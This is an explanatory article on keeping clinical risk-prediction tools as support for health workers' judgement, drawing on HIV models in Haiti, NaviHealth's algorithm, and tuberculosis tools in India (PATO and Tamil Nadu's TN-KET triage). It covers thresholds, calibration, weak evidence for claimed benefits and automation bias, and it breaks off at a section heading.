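# Keeping clinical risk-prediction tools as support for staff judgement in public health programmes

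## What does it mean for a risk score to support a decision rather than make it?

Clinical risk-prediction tools estimate how likely a patient is to have a particular bad outcome within a set time, for example to die within a year of starting treatment or to stop collecting medicines within three months. This estimate is the patient's risk score. Risk scores are useful to public health programmes for diseases such as HIV and tuberculosis because these programmes treat very large numbers of people with a small, fairly fixed staff, and some patients need far more attention than others.

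How a programme uses a risk score is separate from how good the score is. In decision support, the score is one input to a decision that a member of staff makes and could make differently. For example, a nurse may look at the score and then form her own view of the patient. Another programme may use the same score to cancel a home visit before anyone has looked at the file, which is not decision support. Decision support depends on staff discretion, which means that health workers are really free to act against a score, or go beyond it, without penalty when they have a reason.

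### From past records to a flag

Developers build a risk tool from patients whose outcomes they already know. In *Predicting death and lost to follow-up among adults initiating antiretroviral therapy*, McNairy, Jannat-Khah and colleagues (2018) used the records of 7,031 adults who started antiretroviral therapy, the drugs that control HIV, at six clinics in Haiti between 2007 and 2013. Within a year, 242 were known to have died. Another 1,521 were lost to follow-up, which in this study meant that they had no recorded visit after the first year and were not known to have died or transferred. The team used six facts from the start of treatment: age, sex, weight, CD4 count (a blood measure of how badly the virus has damaged the immune system), clinical stage of the disease, and whether the patient also had tuberculosis. They fitted one model for death and another for loss to follow-up using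 logistic regression, a standard method that weights each fact so that the total tracks the odds of the outcome as closely as possible.

The team reduced the death model to a points table. Being male adds 1 point, a weight under 50 kg adds 3, a CD4 count of 50 or less adds 3, and the most advanced clinical stage adds 2. The absence of a tuberculosis diagnosis also adds 2. The team's guess is that patients with that diagnosis are often those who kept coming back long enough for the clinic to make it. A man of 55 who weighs 58 kg, with a CD4 count of 50, stage 4 disease and no tuberculosis diagnosis, scores 9. Patients with 7 points or more had a 14–19% risk of dying within the year, against less than 2% for those with 3 or fewer. The team meant the table for all staff, from clinicians to peer educators.

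A score becomes a flag, a mark on the patient's file, when someone picks a threshold. In the Haitian data, after the team had filled in the missing outcomes by statistical estimate, a threshold of 7 points would flag 721 patients, and 100 of the 297 deaths were among them. Recall, the share of patients with the bad outcome whom the tool flagged, is therefore 100 out of 297, or 34%. Precision, the share of flagged patients who go on to have the bad outcome, is 100 out of 721, or 14%. Lowering the threshold to 6 points with the same model raises recall to 54%, but precision falls to just under 10% and the number of patients to look after more than doubles, to 1,651. At either threshold the great majority of flagged patients survive the year, so a flag is a reason for staff to look at the patient rather than a diagnosis.

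Researchers judge a model across all thresholds at once with the C-statistic, which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome above a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1. The Haitian death model scored 0.75, and it scored 0.69 among 1,835 patients at a different clinic. The model for loss to follow-up scored 0.59. McNairy and colleagues judged it too weak for clinical use and did not test it further.

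The team had a likely explanation for why this outcome was harder to predict than others. "Lost" patients are a mix of people who have died without the clinic knowing, people who have moved to another clinic without saying so, and people who have given up treatment. Whether a person gives up probably depends less on weight or CD4 count than on money, family and circumstances that clinics do not routinely record. The team also suspected that whether patients kept appointments and collected medicines would be a better guide than facts from the first day.

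Later work in Haiti supports that last suspicion, with reservations. Wu, Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *Applying Machine Learning to Predict Loss to Follow-Up*, used the visit, refill and laboratory history of 115,822 patients in the national records to predict loss within three months, with a C-statistic of 0.896. But this was an easier task in some ways. They included only patients who already had at least two refills, two visits and two viral-load tests, which excludes most of the people the 2018 model was for, those just starting treatment. They also counted a patient as lost at 28 days late for a refill, and they tested the model on a random quarter of the same patients rather than on a later year or on other clinics. Their C-statistic is far above the mean of 0.668 that Kwarah, da-Costa Vroom and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating predictive performance, validity, and applicability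 of machine learning models*, a review of 12 models for HIV treatment interruption, about three-quarters of which were at high risk of bias.

That review found that developers often failed to check calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk. The C-statistic does not detect poor calibration because it measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. If a model predicted double the true risk for every patient, its C-statistic would be unchanged, but a nurse who read "40%" for a patient whose true risk was 20% would be badly misled.

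Wu and colleagues also worked out what different thresholds would mean for staff. These are their results for the first three months, among the roughly 29,000 patients they had set aside for testing:

| Patients flagged | Number flagged | Later lost to follow-up | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring 1% | 290 | 223 | 10% | 77% |
| Highest-scoring 5% | 1,448 | 892 | 40% | 62% |
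| Highest-scoring 10% | 2,896 | 1,343 | 60% | 46% |

Even at the widest of these thresholds, more than half of the patients this strong model flagged would have stayed in care anyway, and it would have missed nearly 900 patients who dropped out. Only staff could have noticed that those patients were at risk.

### How binding a tool can be

Engineers and clinicians have drawn up several scales of automation. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) offered a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far, and warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. American medical billing uses three classes, assistive, augmentative and autonomous, which *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* defines by the work the machine does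 relative to the physician's. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* lists who has the authority to decide at each level. A treatment programme only needs to ask what the health worker can still decide once a patient scores high, for example when the score of a woman on HIV treatment suggests that she will miss her next refill.

| How the programme uses the score | What happens | What staff can still decide |
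|---|---|---|
| Score on a screen | Her file shows the estimated risk | Whether the risk matters, what to do, and whether someone with a lower score needs help more |
| Flag | A mark appears by her name | What to do about her and whom else to see, though someone else has settled what counts as high |
| Recommended action | The screen adds advice to visit her at home | Whether to take the advice or do something different |
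| Default | A visit enters the worker's schedule unless she removes it | Whether to opt out, at the cost of some effort and perhaps a written reason |
| Required action | The worker must make the visit | How to conduct the visit, but not whether to make it |
| Automatic action | The system sends a message or changes the appointment by itself | Nothing beforehand; at most, staff can undo it later |

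The first three uses are decision support under any interpretation. A default is a borderline case. It counts as support if opting out takes little effort, such as one click, but not if staff have to phone the district office. Required and automatic actions are not decision support, though they are not necessarily wrong. Automatically texting a reminder to every high-scoring patient does little harm when the score is mistaken, whereas automatically dropping home visits to low-scoring patients could do a great deal of harm.

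Any such table is limited because it describes rules, which are only part of what staff respond to. If a supervisor starts asking every Monday why flagged patients have not been visited, the flag becomes close to a required action, even though the software has not changed.

The best-documented case of a prediction turning from a guide into a rule comes from an American health insurer. Ross and Herman (2023) investigated NaviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, for the news outlet STAT. Its algorithm compares an older patient leaving hospital with a database of six million earlier patients and estimates how many days of nursing-home care the new patient will need. The company called the estimate a guide, and several former employees had found it helpful when used that way. But in 2022 managers expected case managers to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the predicted days, and in 2023 within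 1%. Under the 2023 target, ten patients predicted to need 100 days in total could stay 101. Former employees said that missing the target exposed them to discipline and possibly dismissal; one said, "you'd better make it happen or there's consequences". They objected to how the company applied the algorithm rather than to the algorithm itself.

UnitedHealth denies this account. It says that medical directors make adverse coverage decisions using Medicare's criteria, and that the target was one of several performance measures. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, reports that a lawsuit over the dispute, filed in November 2023, has survived a major challenge and forced the company to turn over internal information.

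A public tuberculosis or HIV programme doesn't have an insurer's financial motive to send patients home early, but it does have targets and supervisors, which are what turned NaviHealth's guide into a rule. Two other details from Ross and Herman also apply to public programmes. At NaviHealth a physician made the final call, but when staff complained that one of these physicians kept overturning their recommendations, a supervisor conceded that the reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". And one case manager had 27 patients to handle, or 40 in a bad week. A worker with 40 files and no time will tend to go along with the score, whatever the manual permits. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output too readily, by acting on a wrong flag or missing what the machine did not flag, makes this more likely.

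### What is particular to public health programmes

Every patient should receive a treatment programme's standard care, whatever their score. In the clinics that McNairy and colleagues studied, this meant monthly visits for three months and quarterly visits after that, monthly medicines, peer counselling, and field workers who searched for up to six months for anyone who missed an appointment. A risk tool is supposed to help staff add to this care for patients who need more. The same paper also describes using the low-risk end of the ranking to identify stable patients who may need fewer clinic visits, which many patients prefer and which would relieve crowded clinics. Reducing visits seems sensible when a clinician has examined the patient and found her stable. A low score alone is much weaker grounds, because many bad outcomes occur among patients below any threshold.

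Staff time is the next constraint. If Haiti's programme flagged the highest-scoring tenth of the 115,822 patients in the national study, it would select about 11,600 people, and field workers who spent time with them would have less time to trace others. The threshold for flagging therefore affects how staff spend their time, so whoever sets it makes part of the health worker's choice for her. Wu and colleagues plan to begin with the least binding option, showing weekly scores to staff at selected facilities.

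Many of the staff who will see these scores are nurses, lay counsellors, peer educators and field workers rather than doctors. They may well know things that are missing from the database, such as that a patient has gone to live with her sister, or that she came last week when the power was out and nobody entered the visit. In Haiti, about a tenth of facilities are, on average, more than ten days behind in sending their records to the central server, and some patients whom the database counts as lost may be collecting medicines at another clinic. This local knowledge is a strong reason to leave the decision with staff. Yet a peer educator is in a weaker position than a physician to disagree with a score from a ministry's system, so a programme that wants her judgement will probably have to tell both her and her supervisor that it does.

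Published research offers public health agencies in rich countries little help with any of this. Harrison, Tatton and colleagues (2026), in *The Current Roles of AI in Public Health Practice*, screened 5,400 records and found only eight reports of AI in actual use. Three concerned chatbots, two symptom checkers, two software for evidence reviews, and one a forecast of demand for health services. None involved a risk score that flags individual patients. The closest was CareCall, a South Korean system that phones socially isolated people to talk with them and alerts public agency workers to possible problems. The workers mostly liked it, and it helped them find needs they might otherwise have missed. It also gave them more work. Some people did not pick up, apparently because they disliked talking to a machine, and a worker then had to call back to check that they were safe.

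The scarcity is partly due to how Harrison and colleagues searched. They left out clinical settings, outbreaks, work relevant only to poorer countries, and studies of tools that nobody had used in practice, even randomised trials. These criteria would have excluded a tool for an HIV clinic in Port-au-Prince and the tools that India's tuberculosis programme uses to identify patients at risk of dying or abandoning treatment. Their search ended in July 2025, and they note that small local teams may use AI without writing it up.

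## How do two tuberculosis programmes in India combine risk tools with staff judgement?

When a clinic in India diagnoses tuberculosis, it enters the patient in a national database called Ni-kshay, and most patients then take drugs for about six months. Field staff have to monitor doses and visit homes throughout, but there are too few of them to follow every patient equally closely. Wadhwani AI, a non-profit institute that works with the government's Central TB Division, has built a model that predicts at the start of treatment which patients are likely to stop early. The model, first called CLAMP-TB, is now called PATO (Prediction of Adverse TB Outcomes). In Tamil Nadu, a southern state of about 80 million people, clinic staff instead check newly diagnosed adults for five signs of severe illness and send those who are dangerously ill to hospital. Tamil Nadu puts much more pressure on staff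 to act when a patient is flagged than PATO's developers do, and there are good reasons for the difference.

### Predicting who will break off treatment

*Predicting Treatment Adherence of Tuberculosis Patients at Scale* (Kulkarni, Golechha and colleagues, 2022) describes how the institute built its model. The team had the 2020 records of 678,952 patients in Karnataka, Maharashtra, Uttar Pradesh and West Bengal. About 3% were lost to follow-up, which in this programme means a break in treatment of at least 30 days. The team trained its models on patients from the first half of the year and tested them on 325,190 who started treatment in the second half. This test is closer to real use than the one in the national Haiti study, which used a random share of the same group of patients.

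The tool flags the highest-scoring 20% of patients because public health experts told the team that health workers can typically give extra attention to roughly that share of their patients. At that threshold, the final model, which averages five other models, had a recall of 0.618 and a precision of 0.090. Its C-statistic was 0.797.

Out of 1,000 patients like those in the test, about 28 will be lost to follow-up. The tool flags 200 patients, including 17 or 18 of those 28 (the rounded figures for recall and precision give slightly different results). The other 10 or 11 are among the 800 patients it does not flag. About 182 of the 200 flagged patients would have stayed in treatment anyway.

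The model still does much better than the alternatives the team tried. Choosing 200 patients at random would find five or six of the 28, and the best of three simple checklists would find about nine. A checklist from draft national guidelines, which covers alcohol, HIV and diabetes, did slightly worse than chance. But the team did not compare the model with the judgement of the people who would use it. A health visitor who has met all 1,000 patients might find more or fewer of the 28 than the model does, or different ones.

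Staff can't easily tell from a flag why a patient is on the list. The model uses about 80 recorded facts, and the most important was whether anyone had entered the patient's bank details. When the team shuffled this fact across patients, recall fell by about ten percentage points. Having bank details on file makes a patient more likely to receive a monthly government payment for food, and Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that the money helps to keep people in treatment. Patients who are unsure about staying may also be slower to hand over their details. The clinic and district mattered too, so a patient's score depends partly on where she collects her medicines. The team left out patients' weight because clinics recorded it too rarely.

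Individual flags also depend on the choice of model. The team compared its best model with others that performed up to 20% worse. For 22% of patients, at least one of these disagreed with the best model about whether the patient was high-risk. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that this is well within the range for other real datasets, but these patients' flags might still have been different if the developers had picked another reasonable model. A worker who knows such a patient first-hand has good grounds for relying on that knowledge.

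Choosing the threshold also takes judgement. The team tried a single threshold for all four states, then a separate one for each district that flags the top 20% there.

| State | Patients flagged with one threshold for all | Recall with one threshold for all | Recall with a threshold for each district |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnataka | 12% | 52% | 67% |
| Maharashtra | 14% | 61% | 68% |
| Uttar Pradesh | 25% | 67% | 61% |
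| West Bengal | 11% | 40% | 57% |

With a single threshold, staff in some districts would have had more flagged patients than they could handle while staff elsewhere had very few, so Kulkarni and colleagues prefer district thresholds. However, this means a patient in a high-risk district can go unflagged despite scoring higher than a flagged patient elsewhere. Neither method closes the gap in detection between men and women. With district thresholds, the model flagged 66% of the men who were lost to follow-up and 58% of the women.

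### Promises about how staff would use it

Kulkarni and colleagues also set out how the programme should use the tool. Every patient would receive standard care, and flagged patients would receive extra care. Local staff and state and district officers had agreed on what that extra care would be. The team suggested that no patient should be denied care, such as counselling, that they would otherwise have received. It asked staff to use their own judgement when necessary, and told them that the tool was "meant to improve, not replace, current practices". It also planned to interview patients and verify recorded outcomes in the field.

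This is clearly decision support, but the team wrote it while still planning its pilots. The team was also making promises about the behaviour of health workers, who answer to state and district officers, so the developers could only make suggestions and requests.

Of the programmes' promises, extra care for high-risk patients is the best documented. India Med Today's *Wadhwani AI deploys TB treatment solutions in Haryana hospitals* reported the launch of CLAMP-TB at about 157 government facilities in the northern state of Haryana, where staff were to give intensive care to almost 12,000 high-risk patients over 15 to 18 months. In a later account from Haryana and the neighbouring city of Chandigarh, Wadhwani AI describes staff working from lists of flagged patients in an app. By May 2024, health workers in the ten states that then had the tool had made more than 16,000 calls and visits. One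 health visitor, Rabina, also writes down her high-risk patients in a notebook "just for my satisfaction", and says that not all of her colleagues have the capacity to do this. The district's TB officer says that some health workers don't have a phone or laptop to use.

The developer's totals also suggest that many flags led to no recorded intervention. Wadhwani AI reports nearly 35,000 flags and over 22,000 interventions among more than 147,000 patients in 15 states and territories. Even if each intervention went to a different patient, more than a third of the flagged patients had none on record. Perhaps health workers checked on these patients and found they were doing well, which is how staff discretion ought to work. Or perhaps they ran out of time, or made the visit and never recorded it. Asking staff for a one-line reason when they set a flag aside would have shown which explanation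 was right.

There is much less evidence for the promise that nobody would lose care. Wadhwani AI counts enrolments, flags, calls and visits, but to show that the promise was kept, it would also have to count visits to unflagged patients before and after the tool was introduced. In Haryana, high-risk patients also receive a monthly food kit with beans, chickpeas, wheat flour, jaggery and protein powder. If an equally hungry patient with a low score can't get one, the programme is using the score to ration food. Wadhwani AI does not explain who else is eligible.

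The training data give another reason not to cut back on care for low-scoring patients. Some patients in the 2020 records were probably about to stop treatment when a health worker persuaded them to continue. The data show only that they stayed, so a model trained on them will rate similar patients as low-risk. *Learning to Prescribe Interventions for Tuberculosis Patients Using Digital Adherence Data* (Killian, Wilder and colleagues, 2019) reports this problem in the records of nearly 17,000 patients in one Indian city and presents a method to keep such unrecorded help from distorting the model. A low score therefore means that the patient is at low risk if staff continue their usual care.

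### What the claimed benefits rest on

One of the best-known claims for the tool is Kulkarni and colleagues' calculation that it could keep 5,587 patients from being lost to follow-up over six months in the four states. About 9,040 patients in the test were lost, and the model had flagged 61.8% of them, or 5,587. The calculation assumes that staff would give intensive help to all of the roughly 65,000 flagged patients and that this help would always work. If the help worked for one in four of the flagged patients who would otherwise have been lost, it would prevent about 1,400 losses, and staff would have to help about 47 people to prevent each one. The paper contains no evidence on how often the help works.

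The second number comes from the developer, Wadhwani AI, which reported after deployment that flagged patients "who received follow-up showed a 20% reduction in adverse outcomes". Wadhwani AI doesn't say what the reduction is measured against. If the comparison is with flagged patients who received no follow-up, it is badly skewed. Suppose a health visitor phones ten flagged patients and reaches seven. Of the other three, one has died and another has left the district, so the seven will do better as a group even if her calls achieve nothing.

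*Measures taken by the government to use AI*, published by the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare in March 2025, gives a larger figure. In it, a minister told parliament that a 27% decline in adverse outcomes had been reported after deployment. He gave no baseline, place, period or comparison group, and did not define an adverse outcome. Without a baseline, a 27% decline could mean a fall from 10% to 7.3%, or from 3% to 2.2%.

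By February 2026, the claim had become stronger. The Press Information Bureau's *Transforming Healthcare Delivery Through Artificial Intelligence* (2026) stated that AI tools in the tuberculosis programme "have resulted in a 27% decline", and elsewhere that the decline followed "nationwide deployment". Its only reference for this was the ministry's 2025 statement, which had claimed neither. Between these two publications, a member of parliament asked whether anyone had assessed the deployed AI tools. The ministry's reply, *AI Based Diagnostic Tools in Healthcare* (2025), gave results for a tool that screens people by their cough, but did not mention PATO or the 27% decline. This is only weak evidence that no assessment exists, because the question was mainly about diagnostic tools.

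Simple comparisons over time are risky here because these rates can change a lot without a risk tool. In Kulkarni's data, the share of patients lost to follow-up fell by 19%, from 3.42% in the first part of 2020 to 2.78% in the second, with no tool in use. The team attributed the fall to the strain of Covid-19 on the health system. Anyone who had introduced a risk tool that July and compared the two periods would have reported a benefit about as large as Wadhwani AI's 20%.

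PATO may well help patients, and the roll-out was a good opportunity to test whether it does. With 157 facilities in Haryana alone, the programme could have drawn lots to decide which started first and compared them with those still waiting. This is called a stepped-wedge trial, and health systems elsewhere have used controlled trials like this to test risk tools. Neither the developer nor the ministry describes anything like it in their claims for PATO.

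### Tamil Nadu's five signs

Tamil Nadu's tuberculosis programme was worried about deaths, most of which occur soon after diagnosis. *Eleven tips for operational researchers working with health programmes* (Shewade, Frederick and colleagues, 2023) describes the findings from neighbouring Karnataka that shaped the state's approach. In Karnataka, 7% of patients died within two months, and half of those deaths occurred in the first two weeks. Patients who were extremely undernourished, struggling to breathe or unable to stand were 2.4 times as likely to die early as other patients. Staff can see or easily measure all of these conditions on the day of diagnosis.

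In April 2022 the state launched a programme called TN-KET, from the Tamil for "TB death-free project", in every district except the capital, Chennai. *The First Differentiated TB Care Model From India*, by many of the same researchers, gives its goal as 30% fewer deaths among adults diagnosed at public facilities. Staff check each of them, other than those already known to have drug-resistant disease, for five signs:

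- a body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) of 14 or less, which for a woman 1.5 metres tall is 31.5 kg
- swelling of both feet, which lowers the bar for undernutrition to a BMI of 16
- more than 24 breaths a minute
- oxygen saturation below 94%
- inability to stand without support.

A patient who meets the criteria for undernutrition, breathing or standing is "triage-positive", TN-KET's equivalent of a flag. A public ambulance takes her to the nearest hospital with beds reserved for the programme. Science Chronicle (2025) reported around 150 of these hospitals, with nearly 900 beds.

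Hospital doctors then do a full assessment using 16 indicators and a list of 22 possible reasons for severe illness. National guidelines had recommended the 16 indicators for every patient at diagnosis, but many small clinics can't measure them all, and sending every patient elsewhere would have caused delays. Tamil Nadu therefore uses the five signs to decide who urgently needs a doctor's assessment, and the doctor works out what is wrong.

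This second step matters because triage-positive patients have very different needs. In *Comprehensive assessment of adults severely ill with TB referred after triage*, Rajan, Shewade and colleagues (2026) studied the records for 2024. Staff found 6,745 people severely ill that year, 13% of those triaged. Among the patients whose doctors recorded the reasons, 35% had very severe undernutrition, 17% alcohol addiction, 11% severe chronic lung disease and 9% uncontrolled diabetes. Some of the undernourished patients can't manage solid food and need a special liquid feed under supervision, while a patient with alcohol addiction may need a psychiatrist.

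In late 2022, records showed that 90% of severely ill patients had been fully assessed, but researchers found that hospitals had used the assessment form for only 23%. State officials retrained staff in the districts, and by 2024 hospitals had recorded a full score for 81%.

TN-KET also puts its staff under more pressure than PATO's developers proposed. Its four targets are for districts to triage at least 90% of eligible adults; refer, assess and confirm severe illness in at least 90% of those who are triage-positive; admit at least 90% of those confirmed; and keep them in hospital for a median of at least seven days. The confirmation target is odd because it sets in advance how often doctors should agree with the triage. *Sustained reduction in program-reported TB death rate in six districts* (Frederick, Ganapathy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the district of Karur confirmed and admitted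 100% of its triage-positive patients three years running. All of them may have been severely ill, which is plausible for people who can't stand or breathe properly, but a doctor under a 90% target has little reason to disagree with the triage, as staff under NaviHealth's length-of-stay targets found.

Karur's staff went beyond the triage rule by deciding to admit elderly patients and those with poorly controlled diabetes or serious substance abuse, even when their triage was negative.

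### Have deaths fallen?

Frederick and colleagues report large falls in death rates in six districts. In Dharmapuri, the death rate after two quarters of follow-up fell from 12.6% among patients diagnosed in the year to June 2022 to 4.8% among those diagnosed in the following two years. In Salem it fell from 7.8% to 4.9%, and in Karur from 7.0% to 4.7%. In the other three districts it fell by between about a fifth and two-fifths.

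The study is weak evidence of how well TN-KET works, although the programmes do have hospital beds and feeding a starving patient in hospital could plausibly save her life. The team chose these six out of 30 districts afterwards because their death rates had fallen, and in a group of 30 some will improve by luck. The study used district totals rather than individual records and had no comparison group. It had no data for Salem and Cuddalore from before the programme began, so their starting figures come from the programme's first quarter. The state's death rate had also risen from 6% before the pandemic to 7% after it, so a return to the pre-pandemic rate would by itself have been a fall of about 14%.

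A statewide analysis that adjusts for differences between patients was still under review when Frederick and colleagues published. Neighbouring Kerala has planned a stronger test of a similar programme. Under the protocol *Comprehensive Care Package to reduce deaths among adult persons diagnosed with Tuberculosis*, researchers will plot early deaths for 12 months before the programme starts and then look for a change in the trend. This helps distinguish the programme's effect from a decline already under way, but not from the effect of something else that changes at the same time.

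### What the audit found

By July 2024, 11 of Tamil Nadu's 30 districts had not achieved the 30% fall in deaths, although many districts were meeting their targets for triage and admission. Jeyakumar, Kalaiselvi and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Role of triage audit in an ongoing differentiated TB care initiative*.

The team first checked how many patients staff had triaged. The 11 districts had registered 48,905 eligible adults and entered 55,441 triage records in TB SeWA, the programme's web application, which gave an impossible coverage of 113%. The application had also accepted records for private patients and people with drug-resistant disease, whom the programme doesn't cover. When the team traced patients one by one, it found triage records for 41,194 of the 48,905, or 84%, a gap that managers who looked only at the totals would have missed.

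The team then visited 158 patients at home and repeated most of the triage. Sixty had no triage record at all. Of the other 98, the records listed 27.6% as triage-positive, against 35.7% in the audit. A gap of that size could easily be chance (P=0.19), but the totals hide how rarely the two checks picked out the same people. The published figures, including the 61% agreement that the team reported later, imply this split:

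| | Severely ill in the audit | Not severely ill in the audit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill in the records | 12 | 15 | 27 |
| Not severely ill in the records | 23 | 48 | 71 |
| Total | 35 | 63 | 98 |

The agreement is only slightly better than chance. Some of the disagreement has innocent explanations. Only about half of the visits took place within two weeks of registration, so some patients had had time to recover or get worse. The auditors also left out breathing rate, which they thought inappropriate to measure in people's homes, especially for women. They deliberately chose areas with many patients or high death rates, so the results may not hold for the whole state. But the auditors found 16 people with a BMI below 14, compared with seven in the records, and 13 with swollen feet, compared with two. These differences are too large to attribute to chance, and weight changes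 little in the first two weeks.

Staff seem to have skipped part of the check. Almost all patients remembered having their oxygen measured, but only 35% remembered anyone examining their legs. Jeyakumar and colleagues suggest that staff may prefer tests that use a device to tests that involve touching the patient, either because they think device tests are more important or because they fear infection. The researchers also suspect that staff don't always take measurements from people who look reasonably well. If so, staff were using their judgement before there was a triage result, and nobody could tell this from the record.

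The programme responded with training, instructions in Tamil, demonstration videos and monthly lists of patients who had not been triaged. In *Quality improvement package for severe tuberculosis triage in Tamil Nadu, India*, Jeyakumar, Kalaiselvi and colleagues (2026) compared the 11 districts before and after these changes. Missing triage data fell from 38% to 12% of the patients they visited, and agreement between staff and auditors on who was triage-positive rose from 61% to 81%. Coverage fell from 87% to 84%. Deaths within two months fell from 3.7% to 3.3%, a difference of about 18 deaths in groups of about 5,500 patients, which could well be due to chance.

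The study had no comparison districts, and differences between the two audits probably made the results look better than they were. The second audit included only people within two weeks of starting treatment, whose condition had had less time to change. The second team also looked for the paper form when a recent record was missing from the application. Staff probably did get better at triage, since every district held the training, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. Fewer districts carried out the parts of the package that involved going out to check. Only five of the 11 made supervisory visits to watch triage, and six followed up the patients on the missing lists.

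### A number to make staff act

In July 2025, Tamil Nadu added a risk score to TB SeWA. After staff enter the five signs, the application shows the patient's estimated probability of death. Researchers built the model from the records of nearly 56,000 patients. According to The Week's *Tamil Nadu first state to implement TB death prediction model*, the estimate ranges from 10% to 50% for severely ill patients and from 1% to 4% for everyone else.

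Most severely ill patients were already reaching hospital within about a day, but roughly a quarter waited as long as three to six days. Manoj Murhekar, who directs the institute that built the model, said that an objective percentage was meant to overcome subjective impressions of how ill a patient was and get staff to act "immediately and firmly". Tamil Nadu wanted the score to correct staff judgement that it thought was sometimes too relaxed, whereas PATO's developers wanted staff to use their judgement alongside the score.

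But the officials who run TN-KET also think staff can use the score to persuade other people. In South First's *Tamil Nadu becomes first Indian state to implement TB death prediction model* (2025), the researcher Hemant Shewade says that health workers can use it to push for beds, food and transport. Asha Frederick, the state's TB officer, says that it gives them a sense of urgency when they try to persuade a reluctant patient to go to hospital. A nurse in a small clinic may know that a patient is in danger and still fail to get her a bed. The score adds weight to the nurse's judgement, because "30% risk of death" is a stronger argument than "she looks very ill".

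The audit suggests two limits to what the display could achieve. First, the displayed risk can only be as accurate as the signs that staff enter, so if nobody examines a patient's legs, the application may show a reassuringly low risk for someone who is severely ill. Second, the percentage appears far too late to speed up an admission that should have happened on the first day. Staff fill in the paper form within about a day of diagnosis, but in the 11 districts that Jeyakumar and colleagues studied in 2025, the details took a median of nine days to reach TB SeWA, even after the improvement effort.

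Nobody has yet published a comparison of waiting times before and after the display. Tamil Nadu replaced TB SeWA with a module in Ni-kshay in January 2026, about six months after the display went live. The Tribune's *TB death prediction calculator developed for early hospitalisation of high-risk patients* (2026) reports that the researchers have turned the model into a calculator and advise other states to start recording the five signs, which most of India does not routinely record.

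### Why firmness suits one tool better than the other

In both programmes, a flagged patient may well avoid the bad outcome. About nine of every 100 patients whom PATO flags will be lost to follow-up, and the estimated risk of death for a patient whom Tamil Nadu's triage flags starts at 10%. These figures give little support to the idea that Tamil Nadu can be firmer because its predictions are better.

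A mistaken prediction matters less when the flag describes something already wrong with the patient. A man who can't stand up needs a doctor today, even if he would have survived, and the nurse can confirm the problem by asking him to stand. PATO's flag describes something that may happen months later to a person who may seem well. A health visitor can't check this by looking at the patient, and if the prediction is wrong, the patient may not have needed the extra help.

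Staff also have less time to act when the risk is early death. In Karnataka, half of early deaths came within two weeks, so a few days of hesitation can be fatal. When a patient may stop treatment in month three, the health visitor can ask how the patient is getting on, wait, and ask again.

The right response is also much clearer for severe illness. Doctors know how to treat low oxygen and starvation, and they have a form to guide them through the rest. Kulkarni and colleagues list alcohol, side effects, migration, cost, stigma and lack of family support among the reasons people give up tuberculosis treatment. A health visitor can't tell from a score which of these applies, so she has to find out before deciding whether to arrange a transfer, treat the nausea or talk to the family.

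Sometimes the standard response could do harm. According to Wadhwani AI, people in Haryana greet visiting health workers with "Look, the TB people have arrived!", which the institute takes as a sign of how strong the stigma still is. A patient who has hidden her illness from her neighbours may be more likely to stay in treatment if the health worker phones instead of visiting. If the programme required a home visit for every flag, the worker could not make that choice.

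Losing a patient from treatment is also serious, because she may die, infect others or develop drug-resistant disease. This is a good reason to require a small response to every PATO flag, such as a phone call within a week, but a much weaker reason to require a home visit, since 182 of the 200 visits would go to people who were going to stay in treatment.

Even in Tamil Nadu, the case for firmness varies by step. It is strongest for measuring all five signs and getting triage-positive patients to a doctor quickly. It is weaker for admission, which depends on what the doctor finds and whether the patient agrees to stay. It doesn't apply to patients whom the triage has cleared. Karur's decision to admit some of them anyway was sensible, especially as the auditors found 23 severely ill people among the 71 recorded as not severely ill.

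## How readily do clinicians follow a wrong score?

Decision support works only if staff can tell when a score is wrong about a particular patient. Researchers have studied this since the early 1990s, mostly by showing people wrong computer advice and counting how many follow it.

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is acting on a wrong flag. For example, a health visitor spends her afternoon visiting a man because the tool flagged him, although he told her last week that he was doing well. An error of omission is neglecting a patient because the tool did not flag him. For example, the same health visitor hears that another man has started skipping doses, but does nothing because he wasn't flagged.

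### Why people defer to a computer

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt wrote the main early review of automation bias, and Goddard (2012) gives the full version in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*. They kept 74 of 13,821 papers, and about a third of the 74 came from aviation, where researchers first discussed the bias.

How readily people follow a system seems to depend mostly on whether they trust it more than they trust themselves. In a study of skin lesions, for example, physicians accepted the computer's advice more often when they were unsure of their own diagnosis.

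Heavy workloads and time pressure can have a similar effect because they leave people less attention for checking. But the evidence on workload is mixed. In one experiment people did better when the task became harder, perhaps because they inspected the data more closely. Some of the studies also found that people monitored a highly reliable system less carefully than a mediocre one. When a system is usually right, it is often sensible to attend to something else, and this causes trouble only when the system makes a mistake.

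People who are new to a task are more likely to follow bad advice than those with experience, though they also tend to gain the most from good advice. Experience with the tool itself may not help, since one study found that people who were used to a system monitored it less well. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch an error when the system has generally been reliable, they are doing several things at once, and their shift is nearly over.

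Employers can make clinicians more likely to follow a wrong score by pressing them to be productive. Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Automation complacency* that clinicians under this pressure may adopt a tool's recommendations with little or no thought, even when the vendor sells it as decision support. Clinicians may not notice that they are doing this. In a 2023 experiment that the paper describes, nearly half of the errors clinicians made with AI assistance were associated with its misleading advice, yet the clinicians denied that it had misled them. A programme therefore can't find out whether its staff rely too much on a score just by asking them.

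Some of this deference has little to do with computers. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects physicians' diagnoses, describes an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice but attributed it to either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced the physicians' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. A senior doctor's mistaken note in a patient's file could presumably mislead a nurse about as much as a mistaken score.

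### How much harm wrong advice does

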